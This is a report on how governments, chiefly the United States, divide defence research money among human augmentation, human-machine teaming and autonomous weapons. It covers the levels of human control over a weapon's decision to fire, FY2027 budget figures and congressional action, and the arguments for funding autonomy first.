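# Government research funding for human augmentation and human-machine teaming, weighed against autonomous weapons and their oversight

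## Human augmentation, human-machine teaming and autonomous systems

Defence ministries try to make armed forces more effective by funding research that improves people's abilities, hands some of their work to machines, or improves how people and machines work together. Human augmentation is technology or medicine that raises a person's performance above its normal level, temporarily or permanently. In human-machine teaming, people and software or robots share a task and adjust to each other. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. How much funding each should get is now a political question, partly because soldiers, engineers and legislators disagree about how much of a decision to kill a machine should take over, and partly because of the war in Ukraine. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI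 and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in that war.

### The three kinds of spending

A brain-computer interface picks up signals from the brain and passes them to a computer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint study by British and German defence planners that does not represent either government's policy, describes how such a device could make up for the effects of a stroke, help an untrained person do a particular job, or make a specialist better still. The study uses "optimisation" for bringing someone up to the limit of their biological potential and "enhancement" for taking them past it. The distinction depends only on the result, so laser eye surgery in most cases counts as optimisation even though it changes the body permanently, while binoculars count as enhancement. The study's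 wide definition of augmentation covers powered exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that help their wearers carry heavy loads, as well as sleep management and personalised nutrition. It excludes abilities with no counterpart in the human body, such as flying.

The standard example of human-machine teaming is a pilot flying with uncrewed escorts, which air forces call loyal wingmen. In October 2026 the pilot of an American F-22 fighter directed one, a YFQ-44A jet, from the cockpit. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the pilot gave high-level orders instead of steering the aircraft, and that its onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, this arrangement should leave higher-level tactical decisions with the crewed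 aircraft. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July, the U.S. Air Force likewise stressed that a human kept oversight of the weapon's release.

The machine in a human-machine team can be software alone. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists four elements of a team: the people, a machine with some freedom to make determinations, the interaction between them, and the interface through which they interact. Project Maven, American software that finds and tags objects in surveillance imagery so that analysts know where to look first, has all four. The think tank argues that most military teaming is of this kind, with no visible machine.

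A drone that picks its own target, such as Russia's V2U, is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discusses the V2U alongside Israel's much older Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the radar. The Harpy qualifies as an autonomous weapon without sophisticated AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the prevailing definition covers even mundane systems that have existed for decades, because it depends on what the operator no longer has to do.

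Autonomy also has many uses besides weapons. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, use a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense. An automated system follows rules that allow no deviation, while an autonomous one can put together and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal. By this definition, a supply truck that finds its own way round a broken bridge is autonomous, although no treaty on such vehicles is being negotiated.

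### A headset that fits all three

Between 2018 and 2025 the US Army developed several versions of a headset called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) describes a toughened display that began as Microsoft's HoloLens, a wearable computer and a squad radio. If the display only lets a soldier see in the dark, it is augmentation, since the British and German planners list night-vision goggles as an enhancement. But by 2019, Breaking Defense (2019) reported, an Army team had written an algorithm that identified people and vehicles as potential targets, tracked them and highlighted them for the wearer.

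Human augmentation and human-machine teaming differ in how the work is divided. A soldier using a thermal image still does the searching, but can see more. When software draws a box around a vehicle on a far ridge, it has done the searching and the soldier does the judging, so the two are working as a team.

The Army has since abandoned IVAS. Its replacement is Soldier Borne Mission Command, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Elbit America, one of the companies developing the new system, intends its version to support future human-machine teaming and autonomous systems (Taylor, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*, 2026). Rivet, a start-up also working on the system, has delivered 70 prototype glasses and wants soldiers to be able to tell a drone in ordinary speech to circle over a hill and send back video (Defense News, *Startup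 wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, 2026). Using a drone only for video is still human-machine teaming, but if the drone were armed and left to choose its own targets, soldiers would be using the same glasses to launch an autonomous weapon.

Recognition software also crosses the boundaries between these categories. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes an Army program that trains models on images of targets, including camouflaged ones, and is now pairing them with software for groups of drones. Anyone counting the spending has to assign such work to a category. When Konaev and colleagues searched the Pentagon's budget documents, their keywords for "autonomy" included "human-machine teaming" and "human-in-the-loop", so they counted funding for teaming as funding for autonomy.

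### Who acts at each step of an attack

Tan works through a case in which aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade sends a swarm of attack drones after it. Officers call the resulting sequence the kill chain: detect a vehicle, identify it, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without supervision.

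| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software picks up a vehicle | Software picks up a vehicle | Software picks up a vehicle |
| Identify | Software labels it a tank; the operator checks the image | Software labels it a tank; the operator can look at the image | Software labels it a tank |
| Decide | The operator approves or refuses the attack | Software selects the tank for attack; the operator can call it off | Software selects the tank, within limits that people set before launch |
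| Fire | The drone attacks only after approval | The drone attacks unless the operator intervenes | The drone attacks |
| Assess | The operator studies the video and decides whether to approve another attack | The operator studies the video and can halt further attacks | Software may judge the result; people learn of it later, if at all |

Software can detect targets in the same way in every column. The arrangements differ in how the decision to attack is made, and so in what happens when the operator does nothing. The attack is prevented if the operator is in the loop, but goes ahead if the operator is on the loop. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that needs approval cannot attack, while a supervised drone carries on unsupervised unless its makers built it to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, a main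 attraction of these weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or absent.

Official usage is looser than the table. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons counts a human as in the loop if an operator has selected an individual target or a specific group of targets. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch. Tan's tank example shows the problem with selecting a group. The brigade launches the swarm 20 minutes after aircraft detect the formation, and the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. Tan finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation. If they may, a human will have approved the attack based on outdated information about the battlefield.

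A weapon's hardware also does not show whether a human is in the loop or on it. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many existing weapons fall under more than one official definition depending on the mode in which they run, citing a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Tan makes the same point about the Altius, an attack drone built to operate with a human on the loop but used with a human in the loop. Because the setting can change after the money is spent, a budget line for a drone reveals little about who will decide when it fires.

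American doctrine anticipates such a change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting principles from April 2026 that present a human in the loop as current practice and describe future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Assurances about "human judgment" are weaker than they seem, though. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can exercise it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. In the right-hand column of the table, that judgment comes before the first row.

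### Oversight and accountability

Oversight means that someone can notice an error and stop it, while accountability means that someone answers for it afterwards, to a superior, a court or a parliament. Official documents often mention the two together, but a weapon can have one without the other. For example, an operator might supervise forty drones and have two seconds to call off any one attack. If a drone hit a bus, an inquiry could name the operator as responsible, though the operator never had a fair chance to prevent it. If a commander launches a weapon that nobody supervises, oversight ends at launch, yet the commander may still have to answer for the decision to launch. In the case of the scattered tanks, even that is uncertain. Tan writes that if the swarm breaks the law of armed conflict while hunting them, it is unclear whether or how responsibility reaches the commander who approved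 the original target.

Diplomats have tried to sum up what oversight needs in the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) objects that "meaningful" is too vague and contentious to negotiate over, and proposes "mindful" instead. The three conditions are worth considering separately, because any one can be missing while the others are met. For example, an operator with a stop button and plenty of time may have an image too blurred to tell a tank from a tractor. Even an operator who has all three may not look carefully, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

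Some oversight happens long before a battle, during operational testing. Ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions, and the testers report independently of the office buying it. These trials cost money, as do clearer displays and operator training time, so oversight competes for research funds as well as constraining how ministries use them.

### How the United States pays for defence research

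Congress sorts American defence research by the organisation that spends the money and by how far the work has advanced. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research, development, test and evaluation lists the stages, numbered 6.1 to 6.8. Basic research (6.1) seeks to understand a phenomenon, such as how neurons encode an intended movement; applied research (6.2) directs that knowledge towards a use; advanced technology development (6.3) assembles hardware and tests it in the field. The Pentagon calls these three stages science and technology. The later stages cover prototypes (6.4), full development of a system (6.5) and upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production (6.7), with separate codes for management (6.6) and software pilot programs (6.8). Within each organisation's account, Congress funds particular activities through numbered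 budget lines called program elements, which divide into projects and then into smaller pieces of work. Most of the money is discretionary, meaning that it comes from the yearly spending bills. Some is mandatory, which in the defence budget means that it comes from a separate reconciliation law, and it can remain available for several years. Neither the stages nor the accounts separate spending on human augmentation, human-machine teaming and autonomous systems, so an analyst has to work out that division from the descriptions of individual programs.

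### The choice

A defence ministry must decide how to divide limited research money among autonomous systems, human-machine teaming and human augmentation. It must also decide what human control to require as a condition of funding.

Those who would fund autonomy first have the support of US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026, The Straits Times reported. The Atlantic Council favours funding human-machine teams first, arguing that machine speed and human judgment achieve more together. The British and German planners would put augmentation first because they consider people the weakest link in war and think research has concentrated too much on machines. A fourth camp wants rules on what the money may buy before anyone debates how to divide it. In July 2026 three members of Congress from both parties introduced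 a bill with a similar aim. It would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

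## What governments spend on each and how the split is decided

No government publishes separate totals for human augmentation, human-machine teaming and autonomous systems. In the United States, the split results from thousands of smaller decisions by officials who are mostly thinking about a particular aircraft, radio or rifle, and nobody sets it directly. American budget documents are detailed enough for outsiders to estimate part of the split, but the result depends heavily on the method. By one count, the 2027 request includes 442 times as much for autonomy as for augmentation, while by another the two receive roughly equal sums.

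### Who decides in the United States

The process starts with documents that don't allocate money. The Secretary of Defense issues a national defence strategy every few years, and the under secretary for research and engineering keeps a shorter list of technologies the department considers critical. Budget offices in the Army, Navy and Air Force turn this guidance into five-year plans, program by program. The secretary's staff review and change the plans, and the president then sends Congress a single request. In April, the Pentagon released its line-by-line figures for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

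DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, leaves more funding decisions to individual programme managers. They usually stay for only a few years, propose their own projects and end the ones that disappoint. Congress funds the agency through broad budget lines, so a manager's decision to back a brain implant instead of a new material may never appear as a change in the published budget.

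The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one manager, who reports to the deputy secretary, in charge of developing, buying and fielding most uncrewed and autonomous systems across the services. (“Department of War” has been a secondary name for the Pentagon since an executive order of September 2025.) The largest existing acquisition programs are exempt. Research on soldiers and aircrew is still split among separate Army, Air Force and DARPA budget lines, where it competes with each organization's other priorities.

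Congress can change any of this. It normally passes two defence acts a year, an authorisation act that sets policy and approves spending levels and an appropriations act that provides the money. It can also use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending measures by a simple majority. Republicans used it in 2025 to add about $150 billion for defence.

Whether Congress funds defense through reconciliation or regular appropriations affects how much outsiders can see of the spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the armed services committees, rather than the appropriations committees, respond to reconciliation instructions. In the 2025 reconciliation law, Congress funded some named weapons and some broad purposes, without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. The Pentagon then assigned the money to budget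 lines in a spending plan.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department was asking for mandatory money again in 2027 because it wanted a one-time increase in certain areas and more freedom over when to commit the funds. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs in the base budget or a supplemental request instead. Nearly all the new money for autonomy depends on this dispute, which is partly about procedure.

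### Priorities since 2016

About a decade ago the Pentagon presented augmentation, teaming and autonomy as parts of one plan. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, promoted a "Third Offset", the third attempt since 1945 to make up for an opponent's numbers with better technology. The first relied on nuclear weapons and the second on precision weapons and stealth. Work's list for the third included learning machines, human-machine collaboration, assisted human operations such as wearable electronics and exoskeletons, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and networked autonomous weapons. The February 2016 budget request included roughly $18 billion over five years for the strategy, including about $3 billion for human-machine collaboration and combat teaming. That may be the closest the Pentagon has come to publishing a spending figure for teaming.

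The name fell out of use after the change of administration in 2017. In February 2022 Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, listed 14 critical technology areas. Human-machine interfaces had their own entry, separate from "trusted AI and autonomy" and biotechnology. In November 2025 Shyu's successor, Emil Michael, cut the list to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics.

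The lists show what officials want to emphasise, but they are poor guides to where the money goes. Human-machine interfaces were no longer listed, which looks like a demotion for teaming. But autonomy was no longer listed by name either, and five months later the Pentagon asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous systems.

### A keyword count of the 2020 budget

The most careful public attempt to measure any of this spending comes from Konaev and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They examined the fiscal 2020 justification books, which describe each research line for Congress, for the Army, Air Force, Navy, Marines and DARPA. They looked only at basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, which included 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 smaller pieces of work they called components.

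The team then searched the descriptions for two sets of keywords. It tagged 789 components (34%) as related to autonomy and 287 (12%) as related to AI. More than two-thirds of the money for AI research also funded autonomy research, so adding the two groups together would count that money twice.

Turning the tags into dollars is harder. Counting all the funding for every program element that matches a keyword includes unrelated projects, since an element contains about 16 components on average. Counting only the matching components gives a closer figure, but probably one that is too low, because some projects do not break down their costs that far. Program managers also have a reason to mention AI in descriptions of work that barely uses it. For these reasons, Konaev and colleagues gave a range of estimates and advised readers to treat them more as a sign of priorities than as a financial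 account.

The main difficulty in measuring the split between people and machines is that the autonomy keywords also cover teaming. A display that helps a pilot supervise four drones would count as autonomy, and so would software that lets the drones operate without the pilot. The Pentagon's own summary for fiscal 2021 also included "human/machine teaming" in a $1.7 billion request for autonomy. No calculation from these totals can separate teaming from the rest of autonomy.

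Neither set of keywords includes terms for human augmentation, such as exoskeletons, drugs or brain implants, although "human-machine interface" might have matched some work on brain-computer interfaces, which would then have been counted as autonomy. The 34% figure therefore shows that autonomy was already a common theme in American military research by 2020, but not that it was drawing money away from research on augmenting people.

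### The fiscal 2027 request

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the amount for every unclassified research line in the current request. In total, the Pentagon asked for $343.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation, with $218.8 billion in discretionary money and $124.9 billion in mandatory money.

One budget line pays for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office the Pentagon created in late 2025 to develop and field uncrewed and autonomous systems. Breaking Defense (2026) described it as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier drive to field drones in large numbers. The line rises from $225.9 million in 2026 to a requested $54.6 billion, of which $1 billion is discretionary. By comparison, the Air Force's two lines for "human effectiveness", one for applied research and one for advanced development, fall from a combined $164.8 million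 to $123.5 million.

Dividing one by the other gives three very different results:

- In 2026, DAWG received 1.4 times as much as the human effectiveness lines.
- In the 2027 discretionary request, it would receive 8 times as much.
- In the whole 2027 request, it would receive 442 times as much.

The arithmetic is correct in each case, and each figure is misleading.

The 2026 ratio of 1.4 to 1 leaves out most of that year's money for uncrewed systems. A neighbouring budget line, Unmanned System Common Development, had $1,012.0 million in 2026, but the Pentagon requested only $36.7 million for it in 2027. Including that line raises the 2026 ratio to about 7.5 to 1, almost the same as in the discretionary request for 2027.

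The subtotals in the R-1 add up only if DAWG's entire $225.9 million came from the 2025 reconciliation law, so the group had no discretionary research money in 2026. The $1 billion in the 2027 request would be its first.

**The figure of 442 to 1** compares a research line with something much broader. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the $53.6 billion in mandatory money as follows:

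| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.85 | Uncrewed systems for air, land, sea and underwater use |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.40 | Defences for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | Software, control layers, interfaces and testing |
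| Force generation | 4.32 | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Purchases, defences against drones, and logistics make up 84% of the total. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the sum covers procurement, operations, training and sustainment for all the department's uncrewed efforts. The Pentagon also calls it a "multi-year" investment, whereas the Air Force's human effectiveness lines cover a single year. The DAWG line is listed under prototypes in the research budget, but it is more than twice the combined $25.7 billion request for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development.

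The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is the item in the table closest to autonomy research, and it would still be 36 times the human effectiveness request. But some of it is for teaming, because it would pay for interfaces, mission control and "intent-based tasking", in which an operator states a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. A pilot who gives orders to an uncrewed escort does much the same.

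The 8-to-1 ratio avoids these problems by counting only annual funding, but it uses one office's budget to represent spending on autonomy and two Air Force budget lines to represent spending on people. Including other budget lines would be at least as justified.

| Research line | 2026 total ($ million) | 2027 discretionary request ($ million) | 2027 mandatory request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
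| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 225.9 | 1,000.0 | 53,599.7 |
| Unmanned System Common Development | 1,012.0 | 2.0 | 34.6 |
| Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 827.3 | 1,373.7 | 0 |
| Air Force human effectiveness (two lines) | 164.8 | 123.5 | 0 |
| Army soldier technology (four lines) | 428.6 | 199.5 | 0 |
| Army night vision, engineering development | 461.3 | 418.4 | 0 |
| DARPA Warfighting Performance | 395.2 | 364.1 | 0 |

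Collaborative Combat Aircraft are the Air Force's uncrewed escorts, including the YFQ-44A that an F-22 pilot directed in October. This is the clearest teaming program in the budget, and the Pentagon requested more discretionary money for it than for DAWG. It could just as well count as autonomy, because much of the work is getting an aircraft to fly and fight without a pilot at the controls. Moving it from one category to the other changes the comparison by $1.4 billion.

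The budget lines about people also mix different kinds of work. The Air Force laboratory that does the human effectiveness research works on training and human-machine teaming as well as on the body. Two of the four Army lines have "Soldier Lethality" in their titles, which could cover a better rifle sight as easily as a study of fatigue. Night-vision equipment counts as augmentation under the wide definition that British and German planners use, but many people would consider it ordinary gear. HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance*, a summary of the 2026 budget entry for the DARPA line of that name, describes applied research on biologically based materials and biomedical technology to support both personnel and platforms, which could include a new coating for a ship's hull.

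These lines total $1.1 billion in the 2027 request, slightly more than the discretionary request for DAWG. Counting them all as augmentation eliminates autonomy's 8 to 1 advantage without any change in funding. This broad count overstates augmentation spending, and the narrow count understates it. The broad count also omits the many smaller drone and robotics lines in the service budgets from the autonomy side.

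Any count from public documents is also incomplete. Classified programs account for $58.7 billion of the discretionary research request, more than a quarter of the total, and nobody outside the government can say how much of that goes to autonomy.

### Is research on people losing ground?

The direction of change may be more informative than the ratios. Every line in the table about people would shrink in 2027, while total discretionary research spending would rise by half. The Army's four soldier lines would lose 53%. The account for independent operational testing would also shrink.

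Some of this reflects wider cuts to early research. Army applied research falls by 40% in the request, and vehicle and ground technology lose more than half of their funding, as does soldier technology. But research on people is cut more than average. The largest Army soldier line in applied research falls by 70%, and the Air Force's applied research on human effectiveness falls by 29%, compared with 21% for all Air Force applied research.

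Comparing the 2027 request with the final 2026 budget exaggerates the cuts, because a request is not strictly comparable with a final budget. The Pentagon requested $278.1 million for DARPA's Warfighting Performance line for 2026, but the final budget was $395.2 million, including $87.5 million from the reconciliation law. The $364.1 million requested for 2027 is 8% below that final figure but 31% above the 2026 request. Compared with actual spending in 2025, the Army soldier lines would fall by 23% and the Air Force human effectiveness lines by 14%, which are much smaller cuts than those measured against the final 2026 budget.

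The public figures indicate that the Pentagon wants to spend far more on buying and operating autonomous systems but has not asked for a comparable increase in research on human performance. All the mandatory money in the table is for uncrewed systems. It is much less certain whether autonomy research is growing at the expense of augmentation research, because the biggest increases are not for research and would come from a separate law.

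### What Congress has done with the request

Congress has so far declined to provide most of the money for DAWG. The House acted first. Its Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for the group in its bill, the exact amount of the discretionary request, and $1.4 billion for a joint task force that defends against small drones. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty* reports that the committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27. The committee's Republican majority supported the president's priorities but disliked paying for major defence purchases through reconciliation, which the committee called "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

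The armed services committees were enthusiastic about the organisation but less specific about its budget. In June the Senate committee's policy bill proposed a new combatant command for autonomous systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July, but neither bill appropriates money.

Senate appropriators released their bill on 16 November. They moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as mandatory spending into the yearly budget. Some of that money goes to DAWG, but the published accounts leave some doubt about the amount. MeriTalk reports "an additional $3 billion" for the group, within $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, which relays a Breaking Defense story, says the bill provides $3 billion. The total would be $4 billion if "additional" means on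 top of the $1 billion request, and $3 billion otherwise.

Whether the sum is $3 billion or $4 billion, it is a large increase on 2026 and under 8% of what the Pentagon requested. If Congress also funded the Air Force's human effectiveness lines as requested, the ratio would be 24 to 1 with $3 billion and 32 to 1 with $4 billion. Under the House bill, it would stay at 8 to 1.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues against one-time money because companies invest in factories and research when they expect orders to continue, and a single infusion of cash doesn't give them that expectation. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed the law. That delay also weakens the Pentagon's case for flexibility, at least if the purpose is to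 field drones quickly.

The committee recommends about $92 billion in increases over the discretionary request, but its overall total is almost the same as the request, so it must have cut a similar amount elsewhere. DAWG would gain funding even though the bill provides $203 billion for research and development, roughly $16 billion less than the Pentagon's discretionary request.

As of early December 2026, none of this is law. When the Senate bill came out, the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced a meeting to debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The government is running on a temporary funding measure that expires on 11 December. Such measures continue the previous year's appropriations, but the Senate committee points out that they do not extend programs Congress funded through reconciliation. This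 is a problem for DAWG, because all of its 2026 money came through reconciliation.

Congress is unlikely to approve the other $53.6 billion, so the ratio of 442 to 1 will almost certainly never appear in a real budget. Defense Daily reported that reconciliation "appears to hit dead end", even as President Trump insisted that the $1.5 trillion defence request could not be cut. It also reported that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, so a Republican bill would have to pass before the new Congress meets in January.

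### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain publishes less detail. The Ministry of Defence reports its total spending on research and development, but it publishes no equivalent of the R-1 that would let outsiders add up individual budget lines. Ministers announce totals for the technologies they want to promote. Alongside the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament. That promise covers equipment as well as research, so it has the same weakness as the DAWG total. The government gave no matching figure for augmentation or teaming, even though the ministry had co-written a study calling people the weakest link in war.

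The European Union is more open about its much smaller programme. The European Defence Fund started with just under €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, about a third of it for research and the rest for developing equipment. Each year the European Commission publishes a work programme with a budget for each group of topics, and later names the winning projects. One group combines medical support, biotechnology, human factors, and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Augmentation research would mostly fall there, while work on drones and teaming is spread across the air, ground, naval and digital groups. An analyst could read the project descriptions one by one, as CSET did, but would have to make the same choices about what counts as autonomy. The fund covers only joint European projects, and national governments pay for most of Europe's defence research.

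China publishes almost nothing about what it spends on either field or how it decides the split. Its government announces a single defence total each March. The 2019 defence white paper divided spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment, which made up 41% of spending in 2017, includes research and testing along with purchases, repairs and storage. Outside researchers rely on procurement notices, which list what some military units want to buy but omit classified contracts. No official figures therefore support claims that China spends more than the United States on autonomous weapons or on enhancing its soldiers.

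## The case for funding autonomous systems first

People who would fund autonomy first think the human operator is becoming the slowest and scarcest part of a weapon. In 2001 Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, argued in the Army War College's journal that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, now makes a similar case, saying in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, "We were caught flat-footed by the drone warfare in Ukraine and Russia." Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth speaks of an "autonomous and robotic revolution" that upsets decades of assumptions about war.

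Their case rests on speed, jamming, numbers and competition with China. Each is a reason to spend, though on rather different machines.

### Speed

Michael's main example is a Chinese hypersonic missile. He told senators in May that the Pentagon hopes to hit one in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). The Pentagon would use an orbiting interceptor, part of the planned Golden Dome missile shield. Within those 90 seconds, sensors must detect the launch, computers must calculate the missile's path, and the interceptor must reach it. If detection and tracking took 30 seconds and the interceptor's flight took 50, an officer would have 10 seconds to check the data and approve the shot.

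Michael told the story differently in June, at the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). In that version, the defenders have 10 minutes before the missile destroys an American city, and a human still might not react in time. But someone could plausibly approve a shot in 10 minutes, so the case for automatic firing is much stronger with the 90-second window.

His two other examples were a laser that defends a base against thousands of drones and a machine that finds and blows up sea mines. Like the interceptor, both destroy other machines. Critics can fairly object that this is a narrow and familiar use of autonomy. Michael Horowitz, a former official who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used such weapons since the early 1980s. One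 is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically when too many missiles arrive for its operator to handle. Even the bipartisan bill to require human oversight of AI weapons exempts missile defence.

Supporters can reply that some attacks also leave no time for supervision. Horowitz described a missile that flies towards a suspected enemy radar, switches on its own sensor and destroys the radar it finds, with nobody in control after launch. Michael calls the fighting in Ukraine a "robot-on-robot war", and if drones mainly fight other drones, attack becomes more like missile defence. This argument is weaker for strikes on buildings or people, where the attacker often chooses the timing. Michael said that people draw up the Pentagon's target lists and that AI helps decide when to strike.

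### Jamming

A drone pilot needs a radio link to receive video and send commands. Jammers block that link, often in the last few hundred metres before the target, where the drone is low and close to the enemy's equipment. One solution is to let the pilot choose a target while the link still works and have software on the drone steer it the rest of the way. The Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, can finish an attack this way, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

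In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would cut the number of drones used per hit from five to ten down to one or two. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but none of the other three arguments has comparable evidence from combat.

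The evidence, though, supports software that completes an attack on a target a person has already chosen. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control throughout. Jammers cannot affect the cable, although it limits the drone's range and can snag. A drone needs to choose its own target only if it loses contact before anyone has found one, as might happen on a long flight behind enemy lines. Transformer reports that autonomous weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans, and cites a New York Times finding that no weapon yet combines long endurance with the ability to choose among many kinds of target. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is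 autonomous. Jamming illustrates the point, because it justifies autonomy more clearly for completing an attack than for choosing the target.

It also affects which research is worth funding. A drone that has lost its connection can't use a large AI model in a data centre, so its software has to run on board and use little power. In May 2026 DARPA asked companies for ideas for its Materials for Physical Compute in Untethered Robotics project. According to Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket*, DARPA wants robots that can reason without a link to a data centre and without draining their batteries by uploading video. It is looking for ideas that go down to the chemistry and physics of a robot's materials.

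### Numbers

Uncrewed aircraft can need a lot of people. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and the scholar Isaac Flanagan say it takes nearly 150 personnel to keep one Predator drone patrol going continuously, according to Defense One. They say the supply of trained people, not aircraft, limited drone operations as demand grew in America's wars in the Middle East. A thousand such patrols at once would require about 150,000 people, roughly a third of the active-duty Army.

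Small attack drones need far fewer people each, but the Pentagon wants far more of them. Hegseth expects hundreds of thousands this year and millions in later years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Trent Emeneker, who ran drone projects at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said the Army and the Marine Corps each train "dozens" of operators a year when they need thousands (Defense Daily, *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*).

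One answer is for each person to direct many machines. DARPA's other project from May, Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), is meant to let robots form teams by communicating directly with each other. Today an operator might have to send one drone to watch a road and another to search a wood, then reassign both if a third is shot down. With DICE, the operator could set the mission and let the robots divide the work and cover for losses. The Defense Innovation Unit is also running a contest for ways to command drones in plain language.

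Software of this kind would replace only some of the Predator's 150 people, because many of them repaired aircraft or studied the video. Petraeus and Flanagan also think autonomy is not enough on its own, and warn that the Pentagon will waste much of its drone money unless it first works out how troops will buy, train with, use and maintain the machines. Hegseth seems to accept part of this, since he is creating new career paths for operators of autonomous systems. Researchers would need to run experiments to learn how many robots one person can supervise well.

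### Competition with China

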